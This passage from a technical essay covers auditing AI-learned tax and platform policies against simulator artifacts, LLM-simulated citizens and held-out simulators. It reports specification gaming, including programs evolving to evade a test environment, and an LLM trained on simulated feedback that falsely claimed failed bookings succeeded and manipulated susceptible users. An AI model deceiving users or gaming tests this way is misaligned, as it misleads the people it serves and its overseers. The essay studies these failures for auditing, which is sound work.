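Halving the time step requires adjusting everything the simulator defines per step. A discount factor of 0.998 must become its square root, about 0.999, and a 1% per-step chance of an event must become about 0.5%. The test makes little sense in a world like Gather-Trade-Build, where a step is one action by each agent and does not approximate continuous time.

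### Boundaries, limits, rounding and ties

Other artifacts come from rules that programmers add to make a simulator run.

| Source of the artifact | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tax years | Income or spending bunches around the year's end | Vary the length of the year, or give households different year-ends |
| Clipping at a limit | A variable spends much of the run at its highest or lowest allowed value | Move the limit and score the policy again |
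| Rounding and overflow | Totals jump, change sign or ignore small payments | Store numbers with higher precision |
| Tie-breaking | Results depend on the order in which the program lists people | Shuffle the order at every step |

The AI Economist counts income as the change in an agent's coins since the start of the tax year, so an agent can game the tax by gathering materials in one year and turning them into income in the next. Real taxpayers also shift income between years, so a result that changes with the length of the tax year is a warning sign only if shifting is much easier in the simulator than in reality.

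Agents in Gather-Trade-Build can offer at most 10 coins for a unit of wood or stone. The most skilled builders earn up to 30 coins from a house that needs one unit of each, so they might be willing to pay more than the 20 coins the rules allow. If a learned tax pushes prices up to the 10-coin limit, the tax's effect on inequality may depend on that limit. The utilitarian objective needs a similar check because its weights are inversely proportional to an agent's coins. Agents start with no coins, so the program needs a special rule to avoid dividing by zero.

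A standard 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits. A program that adds a tax payment of 1 to a total of 20 million in this format gets 20 million again, so adding a million such payments one at a time would leave the total unchanged.

Overflow occurs when a number is too large for the memory assigned to it. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Lehman and colleagues report that the search produced almost perfect solutions at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved programs applied so much force that the stored number rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot. Feldt became suspicious because the search had solved a hard problem too easily, which is a useful warning sign in policy search as well.

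When several orders could match in the AI Economist's market, the market chooses the one with the best price, then the earliest, and breaks any remaining ties at random. A simulator that always let the same person act first would give that person a permanent advantage. A planner could then appear to reduce inequality by taxing an advantage that exists only in the program.

### Runs that end early

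Some simulators stop when the economy collapses, so the score depends partly on how long the run lasts. TaxAI runs last at most 300 one-year steps. When Mi and colleagues aimed to maximize social welfare for 100 households, runs without taxes ended after 1.0 year on average and scored 2.9, while runs with the best learning method lasted 292.8 years and scored 3,722. If these scores are totals over the run, the learned policy achieved 12.7 per year, which is about four times the yearly welfare without taxes, even though its total score was about 1,300 times as high. Avoiding collapse is an achievement, but the auditor should report it separately from welfare per year.

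If yearly welfare is negative, the effect reverses. When TaxAI's planner was trained to maximize output, average household utility was −22.7 a year. Over 300 years that adds up to −6,810, so a planner rewarded for total utility would do better by making such an economy collapse in its first year. To test for this, the auditor can score each year lost to collapse at least as low as the worst year a surviving economy can have, and check whether the ranking of policies changes.

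The auditor should also count the simulator crashes under each policy and score them as failures. If a team leaves crashed runs out of the average, policy search would favour a policy that crashes the simulator whenever the economy is about to do badly. An evolved program exploited crashes in this way at a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row, played on an unlimited board. It won many games by placing a piece extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited.

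### Accounting identities

Money and goods in a simulator should obey the same accounts as in a real economy. In TaxAI, output Y must equal household consumption C plus investment X plus government spending G. The government's accounts must also balance:

Y = C + X + G

(1 + r)B + G = B′ + T

Here B is government debt at the start of the year, B′ is debt at the end, r is the interest rate and T is tax revenue. The auditor should calculate the difference between the two sides at every step. A difference larger than rounding error means that the program creates or destroys resources. The check must run under the learned policy as well as the status quo, because an optimizer may reach code that ordinary policies never use.

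Gather-Trade-Build allows an even simpler check. Agents start with no coins, trade and taxes only move coins between them, and new coins enter only when an agent builds a house, so the total number of coins should always equal the total earned from building houses.

Even published averages can help locate possible artifacts. For the output-maximizing economy, Mi and colleagues report average household income of 5.7 million, taxes of 6.7 million, consumption of 4.8 million and wealth of 18 million. These households would have to draw about 5.8 million a year from their savings, nearly a third of their wealth, which they could not do for long. The averages may come from runs in which wealth was still falling, so they don't prove there is a bug, but a year-by-year account would settle whether there is one.

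A state can be impossible even when its accounts balance. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by a well-tested energy model. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists ruled that out, it found an arrangement that broke another physical law. An auditor should therefore also check for impossible states whose accounts balance, such as people working more hours than there are in a day.

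### Keeping the tests out of the search

Such faults can go unnoticed through years of ordinary use of a simulator. In the Atari game Q*bert, an evolutionary algorithm at the University of Freiburg found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended and points kept accumulating. This raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game's original developers did not know of the bug even after decades of play, although they had worked on a different version.

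A test also loses its value if the search can adapt to it. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving faster reproduction, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Reproduction rates later rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. When Ofria randomized the inputs, programs evolved that used their speed-raising abilities only some of the time, so many still passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates in the normal environment and removing any program that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

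Removing the mutants that failed the test was enough to select for ones that passed, even though nobody had programmed them to deceive it. The same can happen if a team rejects every policy that fails at a longer horizon or a shorter time step and then lets the planner continue. The auditor should therefore reserve some horizons and time steps for testing the final policy, as with the random seeds.

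## Testing policies that were optimized against language-model citizens

A language-model agent acts on a written description of its situation, so its behaviour depends on the wording of that description as well as on incentives. The checks for noise, calibrated range and numerical artifacts still apply to a simulator built from such agents, but an auditor must also find out whether a policy's gain comes from how the model reacts to text.

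### A tax planner and its simulated workers

In *LLM Economist*, one small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plays all 100 workers. Each worker's prompt contains a persona with an age, an occupation and views about taxes. One persona is a 32-year-old entrepreneur to whom higher taxes feel like "a punishment for success". The researchers used a language model to write the personas from census statistics, and drew the workers' skills from a distribution fitted to the 2023 American Community Survey. They sampled characteristics such as age and occupation separately, so the combinations are only roughly realistic.

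At each step, a worker sees its recent income and taxes and chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Its income is its skill times its hours. The same language model acts as the planner, which can move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 points at the start of a tax year. The planner's prompt includes the best schedule so far, the welfare it achieved, and an instruction to explore first and settle later. A tax year lasts 128 steps because the workers need about 120 to adjust to a new tax.

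In the simpler version, a worker's utility depends only on income and hours. The prompt also includes instructions for adjusting hours, such as working more if working less lowered utility. Much of the response to taxes in this version therefore comes from the utility formula and these instructions, not from anything the model has learned about people.

The other version subtracts a penalty φ from a worker's utility when the language model labels the worker dissatisfied with the tax. The researchers set φ so that a tax one bracket away from what the worker accepts halves utility. In one example, an entrepreneur earns about $180,000 and keeps 68% of the next dollar, above a target of 65%. The effective tax rate is about 22%, below a limit of 25%, so the model labels the entrepreneur "satisfied".

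With this penalty, the planner's tax raised welfare by 93% compared with the 2024 U.S. federal schedule. A Saez-style schedule, which the researchers found by varying the planner's own solution, raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also raised welfare more than the planner's tax in the simpler version, despite the abstract's claim that the planner improves on Saez solutions.

The satisfaction verdicts could explain much of the 93% gain. If the penalty halves everyone's utility, changing every verdict from dissatisfied to satisfied raises welfare by 100%, even if nobody's income or hours change. One worker the researchers followed started with a penalty of about 30,000 units of utility, and the final tax removed nearly all of it. An auditor should therefore recompute the gain without the penalty.

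The researchers did not test the learned tax on people or on another base model. They repeated the simulation with other models and reported 90.0% of the maximum welfare for Llama, 97.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.2% for GPT-4o. But each run searched for a new tax, so these figures measure how well each model optimizes, not whether a tax found with Llama would work on workers simulated by GPT-4o.

### A planner for a social platform

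Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, simulated a social network in which the planner decides which posts users see. They trained the simulated users on real behaviour instead of relying on prompts alone. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the posts and actions of Twitter users from 2020, then trained it to prefer each user's real action to alternatives the original model had generated. The trained model correctly predicted the type of action, such as posting or retweeting, 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the original.

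The planner is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks from a set of options, sees the reward only for its picks, and learns to predict rewards from the options' features. Each option pairs a user with a post. One neural network predicts the reward, and another estimates how far that prediction is likely to be too low, which encourages the planner to try unfamiliar options. To promote contact between people who disagree, the reward for showing a post is

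r = (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) × h × max(0, 1 − 4T)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the stances of the post's author and its reader, on a scale from −1 to 1. The factor h depends on the type of reaction, and T is the reaction's toxicity, from 0 to 1. A language model infers the stances from what the users have done, and an automatic classifier measures toxicity.

In a simulated debate about anti-abortion laws, the planner raised the share of interactions between users with opposing views from 4% to 56%, while average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. In another test, it cut the misinformation ratio from 40% to 24% by controlling how widely each user's posts spread.

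The first result depends on how politely opponents reply to each other. The last factor in the formula is 0.85 at a toxicity of 0.039 but zero at 0.25, so the same recommendations would earn no reward if real opponents were that hostile.

The average stance also moved from 0.01 to 0.38, towards support for the laws, although persuasion is not part of the reward. Real users might change their minds in this way, or the language model may simply tend to generate agreement with the posts it is given. A separate set of runs ended with an average stance of 0.01, so the shift may not happen consistently.

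Huang and colleagues scored the learned recommendations only in their own simulator. They compared the planner with methods from an earlier simulation framework, HiSim, but did not test its recommendations on real people or on simulated users built from a different base model. They also tried the simulated users on data from Weibo, a Chinese platform, but in that test a language model rated only how realistic the users were.

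### Quirks a planner could use

Language-model agents tend to resemble each other more than people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people and 31 language models to play the customer in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test for AI customer-service agents. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human customers, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

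These figures describe customer-service conversations, and economic choices may vary more or less than these conversations do. But if simulated entrepreneurs vary too little, a tax rate that satisfies all of them could dissatisfy many real ones. Suppose every simulated entrepreneur becomes dissatisfied when the effective tax rate reaches 25%. A planner can charge 24.9% and satisfy all of them. If real entrepreneurs' limits are spread evenly between 15% and 35%, about half would be dissatisfied at that rate.

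Simulated people also tend to be too agreeable. Zhou and colleagues found that language models playing customers volunteered information early and seldom complained when the customer-service agent made mistakes. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. A planner could exploit this agreeableness by choosing rules that depend on voluntary compliance, such as an unenforced request to stay at home.

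Agreeableness can also distort judgements of satisfaction. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, its overall scores were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. A planner can exploit this bias if it is larger for some policies than for others.

Simulated users can make an agent look worse as well as better. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) grouped 18 retail tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with simulated customers in five runs. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with participants from the United States, but on tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Part of that increase is probably a selection effect like the optimizer's curse, since five failures in five runs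 can be bad luck.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers predicted results more accurately for some groups than for others. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A planner's score could likewise be less reliable for some groups of citizens, even if the average looks right.

The wording and order of a prompt can also influence a language model's answer. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to make it behave more like the participants, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *LLM Economist*, removing the planner's instruction to settle on a good schedule cut welfare from 84.9% of the optimum to 63.0%. Both changes altered what the prompt asked for, so they are weaker evidence about the effect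 of rewordings that keep the meaning. If such rewordings also matter, a planner could find that citizens react more strongly to a rate of 30% than to 29.9%, or to whichever bracket the prompt lists first.

A language model may also reproduce a published theory or experiment because its training text describes the result. In a three-worker version of *LLM Economist*, two workers kept electing each other as planner and left the third with about 25% less utility. The researchers present this as a textbook case of majority exploitation, but a model could reproduce such a case from its training text and still predict new situations poorly. Huang and colleagues checked their simulator against the expected course of opinion after the U.S. Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, but their base model came out in 2024, so its training text probably included commentary on the ruling.

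A model's recall of its training data is hard to separate from its ability. Seshadri and colleagues kept the service agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5. The agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%, but they could not tell whether this was because the newer model was more capable or because it had seen the published tasks in training.

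### Evidence that optimization exploits simulated people

An optimizer won't necessarily find a quirk just because it exists. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a program trained against agreeable simulated users can learn to win their approval instead of completing the task, but it presents this as background, not as a measured result. Other researchers have trained language models against simulated users and observed the results.

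Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn positive ratings from simulated users. In simulated booking and therapy conversations, the original version of the same model supplied the users' ratings. The assistant learned to respond to a failed booking tool by claiming that the booking had succeeded or by talking the user out of the trip. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug abuse in users who rewarded it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were open to this kind of manipulation, it learned to recognize them from their background and treated most of the others normally.

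This is direct evidence that optimization can find a rare weakness in a simulated population. But the researchers put the weakness there deliberately, and some real people may share it. If they do, the assistant has learned to manipulate people, which is worse than exploiting a simulator error and would not be fixed by better simulation.

A planner might also gain from a few unusual citizens. *LLM Economist* weights each worker's utility by the inverse of income. If all workers have the same skill, one who works one hour a week counts 40 times as much as one who works 40 hours. If 2 of 100 workers respond to a generous rebate by cutting their hours from 40 to one, they receive 80/(80 + 98), or about 45%, of the total weight. Average hours would fall by only about 2%, so an auditor should examine individual responses as well as the average.

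Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment with real people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users, keeping the starting model and the scoring method the same. One simulator was a language model simply told to play a user. Training against it raised the assistant's score in simulation, but in a study with 283 people, the trained assistant won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one (margin of error 4.2 points).

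Another copy of the assistant, trained against a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on messages from real users, won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. The simulator therefore caused the difference, but the experiment does not show which of its simulator's quirks the first assistant had exploited, or whether it had merely learned something useless.

On a separate benchmark, the two trained assistants differed most in creative writing and did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Errors in simulated people should matter most where success depends on how people respond, as it does in tax policy.

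Suh and colleagues found no clear benefit from a larger role-playing model, but a larger fine-tuned model led to a better assistant. *MIMESIS* (2026) also reports an advantage for a simulator trained on human conversations. Assistants trained against its 9-billion-parameter model did better than those trained against GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other user models, though these were also simulated.

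But fine-tuning on human data does not guarantee realism in a new setting. The four specialized user models that Zhou and colleagues tested resembled human customers less than the best general models did. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained with the same basic method that Suh and colleagues used. Zhou's team thinks these models struggled to follow the detailed instructions in customer-service tasks. A model fitted to ordinary conversations may likewise poorly predict how people respond to taxes.

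None of these experiments optimized a public policy. The assistants could choose every word they wrote, whereas the tax planner in *LLM Economist* can change only seven numbers, so it has far fewer ways to manipulate its citizens. In the version with elections, however, candidates also write platforms to win votes, and a planner that writes the announcement for its own policy has the same freedom as the assistants.

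### Rewording, relabelling and changing the model

An auditor can test for these quirks by changing the text around a frozen policy while keeping its incentives the same. The auditor first writes perhaps 20 new descriptions of the policy and of the status quo, and checks by hand that every rate, threshold and payment is unchanged. The auditor then scores both policies under each description, also shuffling the order of tax brackets and possible actions. If the planner's wording gives a gain of 5% and the new descriptions give 2% on average, wording accounts for 3 percentage points. The new descriptions, like reserved random seeds, must not be used in the search.

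Relabelling removes words that may trigger a learned attitude. The entrepreneur persona, for example, calls higher taxes a punishment, so its response may depend on the word "tax". The auditor can replace "tax" with "deduction" throughout, or show workers only their take-home pay for each number of hours. If the result changes, the prediction depends on a reaction to the label. Real people also react to labels, so the gain may still be real, and the auditor should compare the simulated reaction with how people respond to the same label.

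To test whether a policy's gain depends on the language model that simulates the citizens, the auditor freezes the policy and replaces that model with another. If a language model also judges the citizens' satisfaction or stance, the auditor should replace the judge in a separate test. If the gain disappears when only the judge changes, it came from how the original judge scored the citizens and not from what they did.

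The optimized policy's gain over the status quo is more useful to compare across models than its score, because a new model may raise or lower the scores of both policies. Agreement between models is limited evidence that the gain is real, since Zhou and colleagues found similar faults across 31 models. Simulators that share neither a base model nor assumptions provide a stronger test.

### A placebo policy

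A placebo policy is a reform that is announced but changes nobody's taxes or payments, so any change in behaviour must come from the announcement. Suppose a planner proposes cutting a flat income tax from 30% to 28% and announces it as a reform that rewards hard work. The auditor runs the same 400 simulated workers, who all earn $25 an hour, under both tax rates, with and without the announcement, and records their average weekly hours.

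| | Tax rate of 30% | Tax rate of 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| Reform announcement | 40.0 | 41.0 |

The planner compares the bottom right cell with the top left and reports an increase of 3 hours. Weekly tax revenue per worker rises from 38 × $25 × 30% = $285 to 41 × $25 × 28% = $287, so the tax cut appears to pay for itself.

In the placebo (the bottom left cell), the announcement alone adds 2 hours, two thirds of the total increase. The lower tax rate adds 1 hour, whichever description the workers see. Without the announcement's effect, revenue is 39 × $25 × 28% = $273, so the government loses $12 per worker each week.

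The auditor should check whether the 1-hour effect could be noise. If individual responses to the lower rate have a standard deviation of 6 hours, the standard error is 6/√400 = 0.3 hours, and the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6 hours. The tax cut would need to add 2.7 hours to pay for itself, so the conclusion holds within this simulator. However, one language model plays all 400 workers, so they may share errors that the interval does not account for.

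A real announcement might also encourage people to work more, at least for a while. The government should count that part of the gain only if it has evidence that people respond in the same way and that the effect lasts. If the effect of the tax rate differed between the two rows, the announcement and the incentive would be interacting, and the auditor could not subtract one effect from the other.

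For a platform planner like the one in PolicySim, a placebo could be a post about the weather. If the simulated users' inferred stance on abortion changes after they see the post, the change comes from the simulated users or the judge, not from exposure to an opposing view.

### Comparing response curves with human data

A policy can pass the placebo test even though the simulated people respond too strongly to real incentives. To check this, the auditor runs the citizens at several tax rates and compares the resulting curve with data on people. For hours of work, the elasticity between two rates is

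e = ln(L₁/L₀) / ln((1 − t₁)/(1 − t₀))

where L is hours and t is the tax rate. In the example, the planner's comparison implies an elasticity of 2.7, and the plain descriptions imply 0.92. If data from past reforms gave 0.25, the tax cut would raise average hours only from 38.0 to about 38.3, and the government would lose about $17 per worker each week.

The curves should also match within each group, and so should the spread of individual responses. An average fall of 2 hours a week could mean that everyone works 2 hours less or that one person in 20 quits a 40-hour job. These cases have very different effects on inequality, so a planner can exploit errors in the simulated spread even when the average curve is right.

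The human data should come from a study that the language model is unlikely to have seen, preferably one published after its training ended. Otherwise the simulated citizens may match the curve because the model has memorized the result. If only older data exist, the auditor can change the country, currency and names in the prompt while keeping the incentives the same. A match that disappears after these changes suggests that the model was recalling the result, and gives little reason to trust the simulated response to a tax that nobody has tried.

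## Scoring the policy on simulators it was not trained on

Most of the checks so far run the policy in the simulator that the planner trained on, or in an altered copy of it. An auditor can also run it in a held-out simulator, one that wasn't used to train or choose the policy. Fresh random seeds change only the noise in a score, but a different simulator also has a different transfer gap. If part of the policy's gain comes from an error in the planner's simulator, that part should vanish in a simulator without the error.

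### The train-and-test matrix

The results fit in a table with one row for each policy and one column for each agent model. To fill a cell, the auditor freezes the policy, lets that column's agents adapt to it, and records simulated welfare. The table needs rows for the policy under audit, the status quo policy, and a simple alternative. It should also include, for each column, a policy that a planner learned on that column's agents, to show roughly how much welfare an optimizer can achieve with them.

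Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) filled in such a matrix for the AI Economist in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*. They trained planners in a four-agent version of Gather-Trade-Build to maximize equality times productivity, then tested each learned tax on six populations of agents. The original agents have η = 0.23 in the utility formula. A higher η means that extra money loses its value faster and agents are more risk-averse. Three populations have a different η, and the last two keep the original η but act more randomly because their training rewarded randomness 10 or 100 times as strongly.

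| Tax | Original agents (η = 0.23) | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | 10× randomness | 100× randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| U.S. federal, 2018 | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Learned on the original agents | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Learned at η = 0.11 | 253 | 683 | 506 | 140 | 255 | 129 |
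| Learned at η = 0.19 | 308 | 665 | 543 | 82 | 256 | 131 |
| Learned at η = 0.27 | 339 | 603 | 477 | 137 | 266 | 129 |
| Robust training | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

On the agents it was trained with, the learned tax scores 386 and the Saez tax 381. When η rises to 0.27, the learned tax scores 123 and the Saez tax 189. Part of the drop is due to the higher η itself, which gives agents less reason to work whatever the tax, and the score with no tax also halves. Scores are therefore comparable only between taxes tested on the same agents. The learned tax scores 18% higher than no tax on the original agents but 24% lower at η = 0.27, while the Saez tax scores 17% higher in both cases.

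The planner trained at η = 0.11 fails even more clearly. On the agents it was trained with, its tax raises welfare by 30% over no tax. On the original agents, it scores 253, which is 22% below the score with no tax. If real people resembled the original agents, a government that had calibrated its simulator to η = 0.11 would have expected a large gain from a tax that did harm. This mistake would be easy to make, because Zheng and colleagues set η by hand to match one country's income distribution in one year.

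Raising η from 0.23 to 0.27 cuts the value of one more coin by 24% for an agent with 1,000 coins, while the disutility of the labour needed to earn it stays the same. Even a tiny change can matter if the planner has left itself no margin. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. The planner can make a bold choice, which gives it 100 if the agent goes left and 50 if the agent goes right, or a cautious one, which gives it 99 either way. The agent receives 100 for going left and 99 for going right. A planner that trusts these numbers makes the bold choice to gain one extra point. But an error of slightly more than 1 in the agent's assumed payoffs can be enough to make it go right, which leaves the planner with 50 instead of 100.

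### Poor transfer or poor optimization

The result at η = 0.27 is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. A planner trained on agents with η = 0.27 scored only 137 on them. It could have scored about 162 by setting every rate to zero, so its search must have gone badly.

In this column, the original learned tax trails the Saez tax by 66 points, and the planner trained on this column's agents trails it by 52. Training on the wrong agents could explain only the 14-point difference between the two planners, and that difference could be noise, since their scores have margins of ±13 and ±10.

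The evidence is clearer for η = 0.11, η = 0.19 and the original agents, because the planners trained on those agents did well. At η = 0.11, the original learned tax scores 628, against 683 for the planner trained at that value. At η = 0.19, it scores 515 against 543. On the original agents, the planner trained at 0.11 scores 133 points lower than the planner trained on them. An auditor should treat a column as a test of transfer only if the planner trained on that column's agents at least matches the simple baselines.

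A separate test by Zhao and colleagues on random four-player games also showed weak search. A planner trained on strongly risk-averse players scored 358 against them, while one trained on mildly risk-averse players scored 464 against the same opponents.

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues train the planner against agents that mostly pursue their own utility but will give up a limited amount of it to lower the planner's score. This training lowers the planner's score by 11 points on the original agents and raises it by 41 at η = 0.27. They state that the robust tax comes within a standard error of the best score on every population, but the printed figures don't support this. At η = 0.27, for example, the robust tax scores 164 ± 9 and the Saez tax scores 189 ± 1.

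The way they selected runs also makes the scores hard to interpret. They trained nine models for each method and dropped the six worst evaluation runs because some runs failed to stabilize. If the scores were normally distributed, the best three of nine would average about one standard deviation above the mean, so this selection most inflates the scores of methods whose results vary most. An auditor should report every run, because a government that adopts a learned tax bears the effects of its failures too.

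### Interest-rate rules in five models of the economy

Economists were comparing policies across models long before anyone trained a planner by reinforcement learning. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, tested rules for setting a central bank's interest rate in five macroeconomic models, chosen to cover a wide range of views about how an economy moves over time. One can write such a rule as

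i = a × i₋₁ + b × π + c × y

where i is the new interest rate, i₋₁ is the previous one, π is forecast inflation, and y is the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. The closer a is to 1, the more slowly the rate moves.

The rules that performed well across the models used an inflation forecast one year ahead, responded to the current output gap and changed the interest rate slowly. The economists found one benchmark rule that performed well in all five models. Rules that used longer-range forecasts were less robust and prone to indeterminacy, where the model economy has many possible paths and nothing determines which one it follows.

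For example, suppose inflation and its target are both 2%, the interest rate is 4%, and people suddenly expect 4% inflation for the next year, followed by a return to target. A central bank that looks only at inflation three years ahead sees 2% and leaves its rate at 4%. The cost of borrowing after inflation falls from 2% to zero, so people spend more and prices rise as expected.

In a 2000 version of the paper, Levin and colleagues warn that many forecast-based rules may have no stable, unique equilibrium in some of the models. A matrix can therefore contain cells with no meaningful score, which the auditor should count as failures, just like simulator crashes.

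These interest-rate rules have only a few coefficients, so they are far less able to exploit a model's quirks than a neural network that resets seven tax rates every year. In the AI Economist matrix, too, the simple taxes often beat the learned ones on unfamiliar agents.

### Teaching policies and student models

Educational software can choose which exercise a student does next. Developers often fit a model of learning to records of past students, search for the sequence of exercises that teaches the simulated students most, and then estimate the benefit with the same model. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* that such methods can overestimate how well a new teaching policy will work. Their method also scores the policy on student models other than the one that produced it.

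Suppose a tutor has eight lessons and can teach either eight topics once or four topics twice. In both student models, each lesson has an 80% chance of teaching its topic. In one model, students never forget. In the other, a student who has learned a topic has a 30% chance of remembering it at the exam if the tutor taught it once and a 90% chance if the tutor taught it twice.

| Policy | Topics known at the exam, without forgetting | Topics known at the exam, with forgetting |
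|---|---|---|
| Eight topics once | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Four topics twice | 3.8 | 3.5 |

A planner using the first model would teach every topic once and predict a result of 6.4 topics. The matrix shows that this prediction depends entirely on students not forgetting, whereas teaching each topic twice gives a similar result in both models. The developer still doesn't know which model is right, but knows to check whether students forget before trying the policy on a class.

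Doroudi and colleagues applied their method to a fractions tutor and to a concept-learning task from earlier work. They say the two cases show that the matrix can flag a policy that may not help real students and identify one that may. Two cases are too few to show how often the matrix would be right.

Results from other studies suggest that teaching policies need such a filter. In his talk *Where's The Reward?*, Doroudi reviewed 27 studies that compared adaptive teaching policies with baselines on real students. The adaptive policy did significantly better in 14. In two it helped only weaker students, in two it beat only some baselines, and in nine there was no significant difference. Seven of the successful studies compared the policy only with random sequences or other reinforcement learning policies, so the success rate against a competent teacher's sequence may be below half.

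### What makes a simulator independent

Two simulators are independent to the extent that an error in one gives no reason to expect the same error in the other. An auditor can look for differences in four places:

- **Authors.** One team tends to leave the same things out of everything it builds, such as tax evasion.
- **Data.** If two simulators are fitted to the same tax records, undeclared income is missing from both.
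- **Agent type.** Trained, hand-written, cloned and language-model agents go wrong in different ways.
- **Code.** A rounding or tie-breaking error carries over whenever one simulator borrows the other's program.

By this standard, Zhao and colleagues' six populations are closely related. They share the same map, market, program and list of actions, and each of the other populations differs from the original agents in only one number. None of the agents can hide income. A tax that fails such a test has a serious problem, but passing shows only that the tax still works when that one setting changes. The same applies to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, which tests teaching policies on versions of one simulator with stronger and weaker learners.

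*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) tests which system of government most encourages agents to build houses, first with reinforcement-learning agents in a modified AI Economist and then with language-model agents in a separate framework, Concordia. With the reinforcement-learning agents, building was most common relative to trading under a mixed system in which agents vote and the government carries out the result. With the language-model agents, the most building took place under a fully utilitarian system when the program running the world favored equality, and under a fully libertarian one when it favored productivity.

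Dizaji calls the work exploratory, and he measured building relative to trading in one case and the amount of building in the other, so the results may conflict less than they seem to. But they provide no evidence that a policy conclusion will still hold when the type of agent changes. The same person also wrote both simulators and used the same idea of each system of government in both.

Models built by different people can also share assumptions. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) uses four models with different origins, including one by the Federal Reserve's staff. In all four, people have rational expectations, prices or wages adjust slowly, and money has no lasting effect on output. A rule that works only when the public correctly predicts what the central bank will do years from now could do well in all four models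 and fail with real people. For such a rule, good results in all four are no stronger evidence than a good result in one.

A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra simulators. If K simulators have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent simulators. With five simulators and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 1.2. However many more the auditor adds, the number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 1.25.

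Suppose each simulator's error in predicting a policy's gain has a standard deviation of 2%, and five simulators predict an average gain of 3%. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.9%, and the gain looks real. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard error is 1.8%, and the true gain could plausibly be zero. The five predictions would still typically differ by only about 1%, because a shared error moves them all together, so close agreement between related simulators can give false confidence.

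Nobody can measure ρ for policies that no one has tried. The auditor can instead list the assumptions the gain might depend on and count how many simulators replace each one. If four of the five simulators leave out emigration, the matrix contains only one test of whether the tax would drive people abroad.

### Using up a held-out simulator

A simulator is no longer held out once its scores influence which policy the team chooses. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained 15 models with their robust tax method and kept the nine that did best in a validation world with η = 0.27. They also used validation scores to choose how strongly the agents would work against the planner. Their matrix has a column for the same value of η, so the robust tax's 164 in that column is partly a result of selection. The other taxes did not have this advantage.

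The optimizer's curse applies to held-out scores too, so the best of several policies tried on a held-out simulator will tend to look better than it is. Reporting only pass or fail gives the team less information to optimize against, but a bad policy can still pass if the team makes enough attempts. If a worthless policy has a 10% chance of passing, a team that submits ten unrelated ones has a 65% chance that at least one will pass. A planner that keeps training between attempts can do better than chance, as Ofria's self-copying programs did when they evolved to behave differently in the test environment.

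*Notes from Learning at Scale*, a blogger's summary of a talk on the Robust Evaluation Matrix, warns that a policy designed to do well on every model will overfit. A team that searches for a policy with no bad scores in its matrix is in effect training on every simulator in it.

A team can replace a used random seed instantly, but a new independent simulator may take another team years to build. The team developing the policy should therefore use the less independent simulators during development and give the most independent one to someone outside the team, who runs it once, on the final policy. A log of every policy scored on each simulator lets a reader judge how much repeated use has weakened that simulator as a test.

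### A decision rule

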